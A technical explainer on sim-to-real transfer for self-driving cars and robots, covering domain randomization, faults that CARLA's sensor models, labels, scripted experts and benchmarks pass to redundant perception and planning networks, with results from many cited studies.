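A weaker guarantee holds if reality resembles one of the randomized simulators closely enough that any policy's total reward differs by at most Δ between the two. The best real-world policy then earns at most Δ less in that simulator than in reality, and the trained policy earns at most Δ less in reality than in that simulator. The trained policy's shortfall from the best policy in reality is therefore at most its shortfall from the best policy in that simulator, plus 2Δ. Varying the friction more widely won't reduce Δ if the missing effect is not friction.

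Two other conditions limit how the theorem applies to cars. It requires a finite D, but a car cannot recover from a fatal crash. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), the known bounds also rely on a finite set of actions, whereas steering and braking are continuous.

Controllers trained with domain randomization can fail when real conditions fall outside the range of simulations used in training. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) trained walking controllers for a humanoid robot with randomized friction, masses and motor properties. They then added springs to the joints in a test simulator, an effect that no training setting could reproduce. Two of the three controllers collapsed and the third did not move forward. On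 the real robot, every controller trained this way fell on a soft gym mat.

Cha and colleagues instead disturbed the joints during training with forces computed by a small neural network, whose weights they resampled for each episode. Controllers trained this way kept walking in both tests, though in the test with the springs they walked at less than half the requested speed. The method covers some effects that nobody thought to model, as long as they act on the robot much as extra forces would.

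### Choosing the ranges

If a randomization range is too narrow, real conditions may fall outside it, but if it is too wide, the trained policy may be too cautious. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 11 metres to stop with a friction coefficient of 0.9, typical of dry road, and about 49 metres with 0.2, typical of packed snow. If training covers this whole range, penalizes collisions heavily and gives the car no way to estimate friction, the car will learn to start braking about 49 metres from an obstacle even on dry road.

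Chen and colleagues' bound for infinite families shows another drawback of wide ranges. It divides by the probability of drawing settings close to the real ones, and doubling the width of ten independent, uniform ranges cuts that probability about a thousandfold. *Physical AI* (2026) makes the practical point that a range containing the true value is of little use if training almost never samples near it.

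*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compared four widths of randomization range on simulated control tasks and found that results did not steadily improve as the ranges widened. The two widest ranges overlapped with the shifted test conditions but did not consistently beat the narrower ones. On one task, the narrowest range did well even though it excluded those conditions.

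*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the current advice, which is to measure the real machine first and then randomize around the remaining uncertainty, keeping related settings consistent with one another. Implausible combinations can teach a policy to ignore things that matter, such as friction, which affects when a car should brake. Absurd textures can still work because a wall's colour doesn't change where a cube is.

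Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, study a method that automates the choice by selecting the distribution p(ξ) under which recordings from the real machine are most probable. They prove that, with enough data, this distribution approaches the true settings, provided that the simulator can represent reality and the recordings cover the right situations. A log of gentle driving, for instance, may contain little information about grip in an emergency stop. If the simulator can't represent reality, the method still selects the best available fit, which could include a wrong friction value that partly compensates for an effect the simulator lacks.

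Many developers still choose by hand which settings to randomize and over what ranges. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes randomizing only a few settings, over wide ranges, because this made tuning easier. Randomizing the strength of the motors' response brought no clear benefit. Automatic domain randomization instead starts with narrow ranges and widens each range when the policy performs well enough within it.

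### Random clothes on the same bodies

For the car with a camera channel and a lidar channel, randomization can remove a shared artifact only if it varies that artifact. Suppose the manufacturer gives CARLA's 37 pedestrians random clothing textures but does not vary their bodies or gaits. The lidar network gains nothing, because CARLA's default lidar signal depends on distance and not on surface appearance. The camera network stops relying on clothing and relies more on outline and movement, which the lidar network also uses.

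Randomizing clothing in the training data can make the pair less safe. In this invented example, 30 people in every million encounters have an outline unlike any simulated figure, perhaps because they are bent over a walking frame. The lidar network misses all 30. The camera network at first misses only 20, because it recognises something the other 10 are wearing, but after training on random clothing it misses all 30 too.

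| Misses per million encounters | Camera, original clothing | Camera, random clothing | Lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar clothing | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar outline | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Other, unrelated causes | 20 | 20 | 70 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Missed by both channels | 20 | 30 | |

The camera network now misses half as many people, but the car fails to brake 50% more often. The error correlation rises from 0.2 to about 0.42. With other numbers the joint failures might stay the same, but randomizing clothing can do little to reduce them when the shared misses come from body shape.

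Randomizing the bodies' height, build, stride and walking aids would address the shared misses directly, because the changes would appear in both sensors' simulated data. The artifacts most likely to affect both channels generally come from what the two sensor models share: the shapes in the scene, how they move, where they stand and how the simulator labels them. Texture, blending and camera noise mostly affect one channel. A developer with limited time should therefore randomize the shared properties first, even if varying textures would improve the camera network's own score by more. Stretching and slimming the same 37 figures still leaves whatever they all share unchanged, so if all of them are upright, every variation will be upright too.

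### The same random scenes or separate ones

The manufacturer could train both networks on the same randomized scenes or draw a separate set for each. The training objective gives no reason to prefer either option, because it is the sum of the two networks' average losses and doesn't measure whether they fail on the same scenes.

Separate training sets help with gaps that arise by chance. Suppose the program produces a child stepping out from behind a van at dusk once in 10,000 scenes on average. If both networks train on the same 10,000 scenes, there is a 37% chance that neither trains on an example of this situation. If each trains on its own independent set of 10,000, the chance is about 14%. Separate sets require only extra rendering time, since redundant channels don't need matching images and point clouds. But the benefit shrinks as the sets grow, because the chance that a set of 100,000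 scenes lacks the situation is only about one in 22,000.

Training two networks on separate random draws from a simulator does not add diversity in properties that the simulator never varies. If all the simulated figures walk with the same stiff gait, both networks learn that gait.

The manufacturer could go further and train the camera network on 19 of the figures and the lidar network on the other 18. An error in one figure's build would then affect only one channel, but each network would train on about half as many bodies and would probably miss more people on its own. The split is worth considering if the errors differ from figure to figure. If all 37 figures came from the same animation software and share its errors, splitting them would reduce the variety each network trains on without making the networks more independent.

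## How rendering, sensor models and automatic labels pass on faults

An error in a simulator can reach one channel or all of them, depending on where it arises. To make a training example, CARLA sets up a 3D scene, calculates what each sensor would record and computes labels from the same scene. Suppose the scene contains a person in a black coat crossing an unlit street at night, 40 metres ahead of the car.

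### The stock of 3D models

If a developer generates 10,000 single-pedestrian scenes, each of CARLA's 37 figures appears about 270 times. A network can do well on these scenes by memorising 37 outlines, without learning what people in general look like. Adding figures takes artists' time. CARLA's *release 0.9.10* (2020) announced a major extension of the pedestrian gallery, starting with three new models.

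Synthetic data can also lack a type of object, or a separate label for it. Jadon and colleagues trained the same kind of camera detector on several synthetic datasets and tested it on real street images. After training on SHIFT, which was made with CARLA, the detector scored 0 out of 100 on riders, compared with 59.3 after training on another dataset, Synscapes. SHIFT has only 12 of the 19 classes that researchers commonly use for street scenes, and riders are apparently among the missing seven. Further training on real images raised the SHIFT detector's score on riders to 69.6, slightly above the detectors that started from other synthetic datasets. Real data can therefore fill such a gap, but only if it contains the missing class.

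### From the scene to the camera image

CARLA's game engine then renders the scene for the camera, approximating light so that it can draw many frames a second. A black coat's contrast at night depends on the headlights, the light reflected from the road and how the cloth scatters light. If the engine gets these wrong, the camera network learns from images with too much or too little contrast.

Rendered surfaces also tend to lack fine detail. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that fine detail varies less across synthetic images than across real ones, probably because simulators use a limited range of textures. One remedy, PASTA, randomly changes the strength of the patterns at each scale, from broad shading to fine texture, while preserving the image's structure. It significantly improves detection in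 real images.

The next step imitates the camera. CARLA's *Sensors reference* lists the effects the simulator adds after rendering: darker borders, grain, glow around bright lights, automatic exposure, lens flare and blur outside the focal distance. These are generic game-engine effects and are not based on measurements of a particular camera. A real camera's noise depends on its electronics and the amount of light, and is most visible in dark scenes like this one. A manufacturer can reduce some of these errors by measuring its own camera. CARLA's wide-angle camera, for example, accepts lens parameters from a standard calibration.

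### Lidar without materials

The lidar's default range is 10 metres, so the person 40 metres away produces no points. Even with a longer range, the default 32 lasers and 56,000 points a second would put less than one point per rotation on the person, on average. The manufacturer therefore has to enter the specifications of its real lidar.

Other simplifications remain whatever the settings. CARLA calculates the strength of a return as

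I = e^(−a·d),

where d is the distance in metres and a is 0.004 by default. The code in CARLA's *RayCastLidar.cpp* has no term for the surface material or the angle at which the beam hits it. At 40 metres, a black coat and a reflective vest both return a signal of 0.85. CARLA also has a lidar model based on a commercial product, the Hesai AT128, but it uses the same formula. Some simulators do less: iamaisim's *Lidar sensor* describes a model with no return strength at all.

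A real lidar also loses some returns, especially from surfaces that absorb its infrared light or reflect it away. By default, CARLA drops 45% of the rays at random before tracing them. It can then drop weak returns, but only those with a strength below 0.8, which come from more than about 56 metres away. Even at 100 metres, this step removes only about 6% of the remaining points. The simulated coat therefore loses points as evenly as everything around it, whereas a real coat could leave a hole in the point cloud. A lidar network trained only on complete outlines may miss a person wearing the real coat.

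This simplification can also hide a real common cause of misses. A camera has difficulty detecting a black coat at night, and so does a lidar if the fabric absorbs infrared light. In CARLA the coat affects only the camera. A manufacturer that tested both channels in the simulator would find their misses more independent than they are on the road.

CARLA's simulated lidar also differs from a real one in timing. A real lidar that turns ten times a second takes a tenth of a second to scan its surroundings, and a car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres in that time. This movement distorts the point cloud. CARLA calculates all the points in one measurement from a frozen scene, so its point clouds lack this distortion.

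### A simplified radar

CARLA's radar model is simpler still. Its code, in *Radar.cpp*, sends straight rays in random directions within a cone and records the direction, distance and speed of the first object each ray hits. It doesn't calculate how strongly the object reflects radio waves or follow waves that bounce from one surface to another.

In real radar data, the strong reflection from a parked car can hide the weak one from a person standing next to it, and reflections off walls can produce false detections. In CARLA, the person is as easy to detect as the car. The simulator also gives every point on a moving figure the speed of the whole figure. Real radar can pick up the separate movement of swinging arms and legs, which helps distinguish a walking person from other objects. A network trained only on CARLA's radar data can't learn to use this movement.

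### A measured gap: the event camera

Researchers have measured how well a detector trained on output from CARLA's simulated event camera works with real recordings. An event camera records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of complete images. A real one responds within microseconds, while CARLA computes the changes by comparing consecutive rendered images, so rendering errors also affect the simulated camera's output.

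In *How Real is CARLA's Dynamic Vision Sensor*, Tan, Pavan Kumar and Chakravarthi (2025) simulated about 38 minutes of traffic at four intersections, viewed from a fixed position above the road. They paired this dataset, SeTraM, with eTraM, a set of real event-camera recordings made from a similar viewpoint. They then trained seven detectors with the same recurrent vision transformer design to find vehicles and pedestrians. They trained the first only on simulated data. For each later one, they replaced another seventh of the simulated data with real data, keeping the total length the same.

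| Real share of the training data | mAP, day-and-night test | mAP, night test | mAP, validation data (about half simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.3 | 4.2 | 18.3 |
| 14% | 6.6 | 5.9 | 19.0 |
| 29% | 10.3 | 7.1 | 30.5 |
| 43% | 10.6 | 8.3 | 31.7 |
| 57% | 12.2 | 12.2 | 31.2 |
| 71% | 13.0 | 12.2 | 33.2 |
| 86% | 15.7 | 12.6 | 12.2 |

The gain on the day-and-night test is nearly linear, and a line fitted to the seven scores rises by about 1.7 points for each seventh of real data.

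The paper describes the test data as entirely real in two places and as about half simulated in another. The scores fit the first description better, because the detector trained on the most real data did very badly on the half-simulated validation data but scored best on both tests.

The experiment shows that CARLA's event data is a poor substitute for real event data, but not that it does harm. Each step added real data and removed simulated data, so either change could have raised the score. Tan and colleagues did not train a detector on real data alone, which would have shown whether the last seventh of simulated data helped.

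Part of the gap may come from how Tan and colleagues ran the simulator. CARLA's documentation advises running the event camera at a much higher frequency than a normal camera, but they advanced the simulation only 30 times a second. A car at 50 km/h moves almost half a metre between steps. They list evenly timed events and the absence of realistic noise among the differences from real data, but didn't test the effect of each. The experiment would be worth repeating at a higher frequency before attributing the whole gap to the sensor model.

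### Labels computed from geometry

Simulators are popular partly because their labels are free and avoid the errors human annotators make when tired. However, the labels depend on rules written by people, and a mistake in a rule affects every frame it applies to.

CARLA assigns each object a class based on the folder that contains its 3D model, so a model in the pedestrian folder gets the pedestrian tag. CARLA's semantic lidar, which labels each point, reads the same tag (*RayCastSemanticLidar.cpp*). If an artist saves a pedestrian model in the wrong folder, both the image labels and the point labels will be wrong.

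Class definitions can cause faults even when every file is in the right place. CARLA's list defines pedestrians as people who walk and counts people in wheelchairs as riders, along with cyclists and people on horseback. If the manufacturer adds wheelchair users to its scenes but trains both networks to detect only the pedestrian class, both will learn to treat wheelchair users as background.

The example script in CARLA's tutorial *Bounding boxes* projects the eight corners of an object's 3D box onto the image and uses the outermost points to define the 2D box. It keeps vehicles that are in front of the car and less than 50 metres away, but doesn't check whether something hides them, and the tutorial warns that the script doesn't account for overlapping boxes. When the script saves the labels, it leaves out any box that extends past the edge of the image. A developer who used it unchanged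 would train a detector to ignore vehicles that are clearly visible but 60 metres away or partly outside the image.

Chaar, Raiyn and Weidl (2024), in *Improve Bounding Box in Carla Simulator*, describe three faults in the boxes they obtained from CARLA 0.9.14:

- Objects behind buildings still had boxes, which the researchers call ghost boxes.
- Some objects that were only partly in view produced negative coordinates and a box that covered much of the image. Cutting the box off at the image's edge didn't solve this.
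- The 2D boxes of bicycles and motorcycles collapsed into lines, so the researchers left both classes out of their dataset.

Earlier attempts to remove ghost boxes had their own errors. One compared the distance to an object's centre with the distance in a simulated depth image, so it wrongly deleted the box if a wall hid the centre but not the rest of the object.

Chaar and colleagues instead use CARLA's semantic segmentation camera, which gives the class of every pixel. Their program keeps a box only if at least 10% of its pixels belong to the right class. If the box covers more than 70% of the image, the threshold rises to 50%, because such a large box may contain several other objects of the same class.

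The researchers trained a detector on filtered labels for 40,000 CARLA images, holding back a fifth for validation. Its average precision was 0.87 out of 1 for pedestrians up to 50 metres away, and 0.59 for pedestrians up to 100 metres away. These scores are weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the filter works, because the validation images also came from CARLA and had been through the same filter. The researchers did not train a detector on unfiltered boxes or test on real images.

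For a car that brakes if either channel detects a person, ghost boxes are less dangerous than missing boxes. Ghost boxes train a network to report objects it has no evidence for, which leads to false alarms. Missing boxes train it to overlook people, and a filter can create them. For example, when a child steps out from behind a van, the 10% rule leaves the child unlabelled until enough of their body is visible. Until then, when early detection matters most, every frame trains the detector to treat the visible part as background. Lowering the threshold would reduce the problem but let more ghost boxes through.

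The same mistake can reach the lidar network, because Chaar and colleagues also filter 3D boxes by projecting them onto the camera image and applying the same test. If the lidar sits higher on the car than the camera, it may have a clear view of a person the camera can't see. A filter based on the camera image would delete that person's 3D box, and the lidar network would learn to ignore points it could have used.

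### What drives the gap

According to Hofmeijer and colleagues, the gap between synthetic and real images comes from differences in object appearance, environment, sensors, background complexity and scene composition. Several of the studies they review found that more variation improved results on real images more than greater visual realism did. The choice of detector and its pretraining data also affect results, so the simulator may not be the only cause of a poor result on real images.

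Adding a small amount of real data often improves a detector substantially. Tan and colleagues' results roughly agree, since the first two sevenths of the real data produced slightly more than half of the total gain on their day-and-night test. Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest that real images may correct a detector's reliance on artifacts that happen to identify objects in the synthetic data. They cite evidence that detectors trained on real images differ from those trained on synthetic images mainly in their later layers, which combine simple features into objects. A few real images might be enough to change how a network combines these features, without teaching it new ones.

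The review treats this explanation as unproven. Inaccurate sensor or scene models could also explain the gap, as could a mismatch in how often different kinds of object appear. If the shortcut explanation is right, training on data from real pedestrians can stop a network from relying on the sharp outlines of simulated ones, but it may not correct what the network has learned about postures that appear only in simulation.

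### One scene for every sensor

Cameras, lidars and radars have different physical weaknesses, but in a simulator they all take their input from the same 3D scene. If a human figure's shoulders are too narrow in that scene, the error appears in the image, the point cloud and the radar returns.

Lidar and radar have more in common in CARLA than in reality. Both trace rays through the scene's collision geometry, the shapes that the physics engine uses to calculate contact, and the same setting determines what their rays can hit. The camera instead renders an object's visible surface. If a pedestrian's collision shape leaves out the flare of a coat, both the lidar and the radar will record a slimmer person than the camera does. CARLA's 2020 release replaced these shapes with more detailed ones, which must have improved the lidar data.

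The table sorts the faults by the channels they reach.

| Fault | Channels affected | Does a different sensor help? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong body shape | Camera, lidar and radar | No |
| Missing type of object or posture | Camera, lidar and radar | No |
| Missing 3D box or wrong class | Every network trained on those labels | No |
| Collision shape that differs from the visible one | Lidar and radar | Only a camera |
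| Wrong light, shadows or surface texture | Camera and event camera | Yes, a lidar or radar |
| Wrong lens or camera noise | Camera | Yes |
| Error in projecting a box onto the image | Camera | Yes, if the other network uses the original 3D boxes |
| Lidar strength that ignores materials | Lidar | Usually, but not if the same material also defeats the camera |
| Radar without reflection strength or bounces | Radar | Yes |

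More realistic sensor models would remove many of the faults in the lower half of the table, but they wouldn't correct errors in the scene itself. According to NVIDIA, its DRIVE Sim software traces lidar, radar and ultrasonic signals as they reflect off objects and pass through them. How each signal behaves depends on the object's material and the signal's wavelength. This improves on a formula that contains only distance, but it makes materials another input that the sensors share. In CARLA, giving a leather coat the properties of cotton affects only the camera, because the lidar and radar models ignore materials. In a simulator with realistic materials, the same mistake could affect all three.

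Two networks whose training data share a fault do not always miss the same people. At 40 metres, a lidar may record too few points on a person to show the width of the shoulders, so the lidar network might never learn the error that the camera network learns. But with so few points, the lidar network may depend entirely on height and overall shape, and fail whenever people differ from the simulated figures in these respects.

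The studies in this section can't show whether different detectors miss the same objects, because each study measures detectors one at a time. Jadon and colleagues come closest, since they trained both camera and lidar models on their own synthetic dataset. Without real training data, the lidar model scored 16.5 at detecting cars, compared with 76.2 for one trained on real data. The camera model scored 48.6 across eight classes, which rose to 64.8 after further training on real images. Both models suffered from the sim-to-real gap. But they tested the lidar model on the KITTI dataset and the camera model on Cityscapes and BDD100k, which were recorded on different streets, so the scores can't show which misses the models share.

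That two channels share a fault from the simulator therefore remains an inference until somebody tests both on the same real encounters.

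## How simulated physics, traffic and scripted driving pass on faults

After a network detects a person, the car must decide where to steer and when to brake. Developers often train a network called a planner to make these decisions, and some train a single network to convert sensor data directly into steering. Suppose the manufacturer of the two-detector car adds two planners and has the car brake if either one outputs a braking command. Training in a simulator can give both planners the same faults through the physics of the simulated car, the behaviour of surrounding traffic, and the simulated driver they imitate.

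### Tyres, brakes and contact

A planner learns when to brake from how the simulated car responds. *Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) lists reasons why a real vehicle may respond differently to the same command, including its wheelbase, steering ratio, actuator delays and tyre grip. If the real brakes respond 0.2 seconds later than the simulated ones, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers another 2.8 metres before it starts to slow down.

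CARLA's experts, described below, predict motion with the kinematic bicycle model. It treats the car as having one front and one rear wheel, which always roll in the direction they point. The radius of a turn is then

R = L / tan δ,

where L is the distance between the axles and δ is the steering angle. Speed doesn't appear in the formula, so the modelled car can take any bend at any speed. A real car travelling at speed v needs a friction coefficient of at least v²/(g·R), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a 20-metre radius at 40 km/h, that is about 0.63, which a dry road provides and packed snow does not.

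If both planners were trained in a simulation where the car's tires always grip, both will brake too late on snow, and the rule that the car brakes when either planner signals won't help. Other physics engines make different simplifications, and learned dynamics models have different errors, but two planners trained in the same engine share its errors.

A planner can also learn a vehicle's dynamics without anyone intending it. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) tested a planner that receives the exact positions of nearby objects from CARLA, but not its own speed. When they raised the speed limit from 50 to 120 km/h in a scene with a pedestrian crossing, the planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian. The planner had apparently learned to associate a high speed limit with a fast car, which needs more distance to stop.

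Contact physics matters most for robots that push and grip, such as the one in the MIT block-pushing experiment. For cars, it matters mainly in a crash. After a collision, PlanT 2.0 tends to keep accelerating, which in CARLA can free the car and improve its score.

### Traffic that follows scripts

In one CARLA scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the test car, at a moment that depends on the test car's speed. The arrangement of parked cars is unique to this scenario, so PlanT 2.0 learned to slow down before anything moved. But slowing down makes the parked car pull out later, which creates a situation absent from the training data. When PlanT 2.0 was placed less than 6 metres from the parked car, it planned to continue at 36 km/h, into a collision.

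In another scenario, the planner waited for a pedestrian to cross while the pedestrian waited for the car to come closer. Gerstenecker and colleagues solved this deadlock by leaving stationary pedestrians out of the planner's input. That works in CARLA, but on a real road the input would then omit a child standing at the kerb who might step out.

Using different sensors doesn't protect against such faults. A camera and a lidar can both detect a distinctive row of parked cars, so two planners with different sensors can learn the same false cue.

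### One expert, many imitators

Many CARLA planners learn by imitation. A scripted expert, a rule-based driver with access to the simulator's internal state, drives a set of routes, and the network learns to reproduce its driving from sensor data. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, describe how PDM-Lite, a popular open-source expert, works:

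1. It plans a path along the road and shifts part of it sideways where a known scenario requires this.
2. It forecasts other road users' movements for two seconds, assuming that they keep their steering, throttle and brakes as they are.
3. It proposes a speed using the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for following the vehicle ahead.
4. It predicts its own positions at that speed with the kinematic bicycle model.
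5. It sets the target speed to zero if its predicted position overlaps with another vehicle's.
6. It converts the path and speed into steering, throttle and braking.

PDM-Lite gets exact positions and speeds from the simulator, so it doesn't have to allow for poor visibility and can pass very close to obstacles. PlanT 2.0 imitates PDM-Lite slightly inaccurately and sometimes scrapes obstacles. TransFuser++ and SimLingo, two other leading models, also learned from PDM-Lite, so a fault in its driving could be a common cause of failure in all three.

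### Two biases in the leading models

Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, investigated why the leading CARLA models mostly recovered well from steering errors. A model that learns by imitating good driving trains on few examples of returning to its lane, so small errors should build up until it leaves the road.

The explanation was that CARLA's leaderboard describes a route with target points, which are map positions in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average. When the researchers forced two leading models, TransFuser and LAV, out of their lanes, both planned a path towards the nearest target point, which usually brought the car back. But when the next target point lay beyond a bend, TransFuser and TCP, a model from another team, cut the corner into the opposing lane.

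Jaeger and colleagues measured the effect by training TransFuser with target points and then with plain commands such as "turn right". It completed 84% of the route on average with target points and 56% with commands. It never strayed far from the route with target points, but left it 0.86 times per kilometre with commands. AIM, a simpler model that uses only a camera, completed 86% with target points and 50% with commands.

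Jaeger and colleagues take the AIM result as a sign that the bias doesn't depend on the architecture. However, AIM and TransFuser have the same kind of decoder, the final part of the network, where the target point enters. The test shows that the bias doesn't require lidar or a particular way of processing images, but it can't rule out the decoder as a cause. Changing the sensor may therefore help little. If a map error puts a target point in the wrong lane, a camera planner and a lidar planner could both steer towards it.

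The second bias concerns speed. Many models predict waypoints, the car's positions at fixed times in the future, so the same output determines both path and speed. The scripted expert in this study chose between four speeds (0, 7, 18 and 29 km/h), but TransFuser predicted speeds across the whole range. It slowed down in uncertain situations, such as when a green light might be about to change.

This hesitation helped prevent collisions with vehicles. When a version of the model chose the most likely of the four speeds, collisions rose from 0.70 to 1.25 per kilometre. Averaging the four speeds, weighted by the network's confidence in each, lowered the rate to 0.83.

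### Braking for hidden pedestrians

The expert PDM-Lite slows down for a pedestrian who is about to step out, even when a parked vehicle hides that person from the camera. A network that imitates this has to learn to brake without a visible reason. Zimmerlin and colleagues adjusted the expert to brake later and harder, so that it stopped about 4 metres from a clearly visible pedestrian. Models trained on the adjusted driving hit pedestrians about a quarter as often, although the expert's own collision rate did not change. A developer therefore can't judge from an expert's driving record alone how well models trained on it will drive.

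In one failure at night, a model did not brake for a pedestrian who became visible only in the headlights. Zimmerlin and colleagues think the expert would have braked before the pedestrian was visible, so its driving contained no examples of braking this late. If two planners were trained on that driving, neither would learn to do so.

### Moving the cones

In the *PlanT 2.0* study, Gerstenecker and colleagues moved, removed and added objects to see what their planner reacted to. In one CARLA scenario, roadworks block the lane, marked by a warning sign with cones behind it. When the researchers moved the roadworks into the opposite lane or to the side of the road, the planner still swerved. When they removed the cones and left the sign, it drove at the sign.

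The planner had also memorised the expert's lane changes. The expert, PDM-Lite, follows nearly the same curve each time it changes lanes, and when the car started closer to the roadworks, the planner's path ran into the roadworks. Turning the car 10 to 15 degrees towards the other lane made the planner speed up despite oncoming traffic. The expert pulls out only when the road is clear, so the planner had learned to treat the car's angle as a sign that it was safe to go.

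The researchers then left the test town, Town13, out of the training data. The planner's normalized driving score fell from 28.6 to 13.4, while the expert scores about 62. This score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for infractions per kilometre. Part of the fall may be due to less varied training data, since Town13 had supplied almost 40% of the examples and the researchers repeated others to replace them. The planner received exact object positions, so camera or lidar errors can't explain these results.

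### Target-point bias since 2023

Jaeger and colleagues reduced corner-cutting by using a decoder that kept more information about where things are and by adding training images from shifted and rotated cameras. Their improved model, TransFuser++, still had the bias. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) found that the model steered aggressively towards a target point in the next lane, ignoring traffic, even in clear weather on open roads.

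Nguyen and colleagues first changed the expert to ignore road users outside the camera's view, drive more slowly at night and leave wider margins. They then removed the small network that added the target point at the end of the decoder, and fed the point in earlier, alongside the sensor data. Finally, they supplied three target points instead of one. The table gives the driving score on Longest6 v2, a set of 36 CARLA routes.

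| Version | Driving score |
|---|---|
| TransFuser++ trained on PDM-Lite's driving | 22.5 |
| Trained on the new expert's driving | 34.1 |
| Target point fed in earlier | 40.7 |
| Three target points | 42.1 |

The largest gain came from the new expert, although it drove no better than PDM-Lite. Weakening the bias also made the model leave its route more often, because steering at target points had been hiding its poor ability to recover.

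The bias also appears beyond CARLA and scripted experts. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a model trained on about 1,800 hours of public driving data, mostly recordings of people driving real cars. Its developers also had to stop it from relying on target points. They first trained it without target points, then added three but removed each one 91% of the time, so about three-quarters of the examples had none. This worked better than supplying target points from the start.

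### What the benchmark adds

Developers tune their models to score well on benchmarks, so a benchmark can also be a common cause of faults. Jaeger and colleagues found that an earlier model, Perception PlanT, ran 1.87 stop signs per kilometre. Its inputs didn't include stop signs, and the benchmark its developers had used didn't penalise running them.

CARLA's driving score can even reward giving up. It multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor that shrinks with every infraction. If I is the average penalty factor per kilometre, L is the route length in kilometres and x is the fraction completed, the expected score is roughly

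100·x·I^(x·L),

which peaks at x = −1/(L·ln I). For their own model, with I = 0.43 and L about 10.3, Zimmerlin and colleagues calculated that it should stop after 1.18 km. In practice, they stopped it after about 1.5 km, and its score rose from 0.96 to 5.10. They proposed the normalized score to remove this incentive.

Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that the default controller in Bench2Drive, a widely used set of short CARLA routes, often replaces the model's steering with steering towards the target point, in some scenarios in more than half of all frames. Without this override, the driving score of one well-known model, UniAD, fell from 53.4 to 19.8 on ten test routes, while that of another, VAD, hardly changed. A dummy driver that ignored its sensors and steered towards the target points at a constant speed scored 48.6.

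Two models can therefore seem to share target-point bias because the same controller steers both. A shared controller doesn't explain the 2023 result, because Jaeger and colleagues examined the paths the models predicted, before any controller acted on them.

### Sorting the causes

In 2023, most teams collected their own training data, so one shared expert can't explain why their models all steered toward target points. But the teams shared the leaderboard that supplied the points, and their experts drove through them. The teams also fed the points into their networks in similar ways, and none of the leading models trained on shifted camera views. This steering bias is the closest evidence that independent teams' models share an identifiable fault, but it doesn't separate the possible causes. Later work suggests that the design of the route input is the main cause, since changing it weakened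 the bias within CARLA and the same problem appears with human driving.

The table lists the most likely cause of each fault and what the manufacturer would have to vary between its two planners so that they don't share the fault.

| Fault | Most likely cause | What to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Braking too late on snow | Simulated physics | Tyre and brake behaviour |
| Slowing before a parked car moves | Scripted traffic | Layout and timing of scenarios |
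| Swerving for cones in another lane | Few kinds of obstacle in CARLA | Obstacles and their positions |
| Repeating one lane change | Shared expert | Expert |
| Missing a pedestrian who appears late | Expert's access to hidden information | Expert, or what it can access |
| Running stop signs | Benchmark | Tests used during development |
| Steering at the target point | Copied design | Route input and how the network uses it |

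Most of this evidence comes from one research community. Andreas Geiger of the University of Tübingen co-wrote the 2023, 2024 and 2025 studies and *LEAD*, and his colleagues built several of the models these papers examine. Other groups could usefully repeat the object-moving tests on models with different experts.

### Four drivers and a wall

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven learned drivers on pairs of CARLA routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one includes something new, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The drivers' success rates were 22.8% lower on average on the changed routes. A scripted expert extended for the new scenarios succeeded on 95% of them, so nearly all were solvable.

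The results for one scenario show that the four strongest drivers failed on the same routes, which an average doesn't show. In this scenario, a wall blocks the whole road, usually with a full-size picture of a road printed on it. The four drivers scored close to 100 on the matching ordinary routes and zero with the wall. Since each driver failed every time, any two of them would have failed together every time.

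The four drivers have different inputs. SimLingo uses one camera, HiP-AD uses six, and TransFuser++ combines a camera with lidar. The road printed on the wall could fool a camera, but the solid wall still produced lidar points. PlanT 2.0 receives object positions, though the only static obstacles in its training data came from roadworks. Three of the four learned from PDM-Lite, but HiP-AD, which trained on a different dataset, also failed.

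The fault more likely comes from a situation missing from the training data than from one expert's driving style, because standard CARLA data rarely shows a driver stopping and waiting at a completely blocked road. If so, using a different sensor or a different expert would not be enough, and at least one planner would need examples of blocked roads.

### Driving outside CARLA

Driving models trained in the CARLA simulator have controlled real cars. *Simulation-based reinforcement learning for real-world autonomous driving* (2019) trained models with randomized settings on maps that included copies of about half the test area, then tested them in nine real-world scenarios. The part of the system that interpreted camera images was also trained on real images.

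Huang and colleagues drove a full-size Ford van in Madison, Wisconsin, using a policy trained without real driving data. The van followed another car, avoided obstacles and obeyed stop signs. One added module used a pre-trained network to turn camera images into the kind of overhead map that CARLA supplies, and another converted the policy's outputs into commands suited to the van. Without such modules, performance fell far below a usable level. If two redundant planners in a car shared these modules, they would also share the modules' faults.

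Nguyen and colleagues used CARLA data only to teach their model to recognise its surroundings, because their scripted expert drives differently from people. This slightly raised scores on three benchmarks based on real recordings (from 85.4 to 86.4 on NAVSIM, for example), but they have not tested the model in a real car.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and Tonella (2026), in *PCLA-Bridge*, write that the top driving agents in the CARLA simulator still transfer poorly to reality. They cite *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025), which covers about 100 papers and lists transfer to the real world among the field's persistent challenges. Simulated and real driving differ in appearance, vehicle dynamics and the behaviour of other traffic. These differences are good reasons to expect poor transfer, but they are not measurements of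 it on a road.

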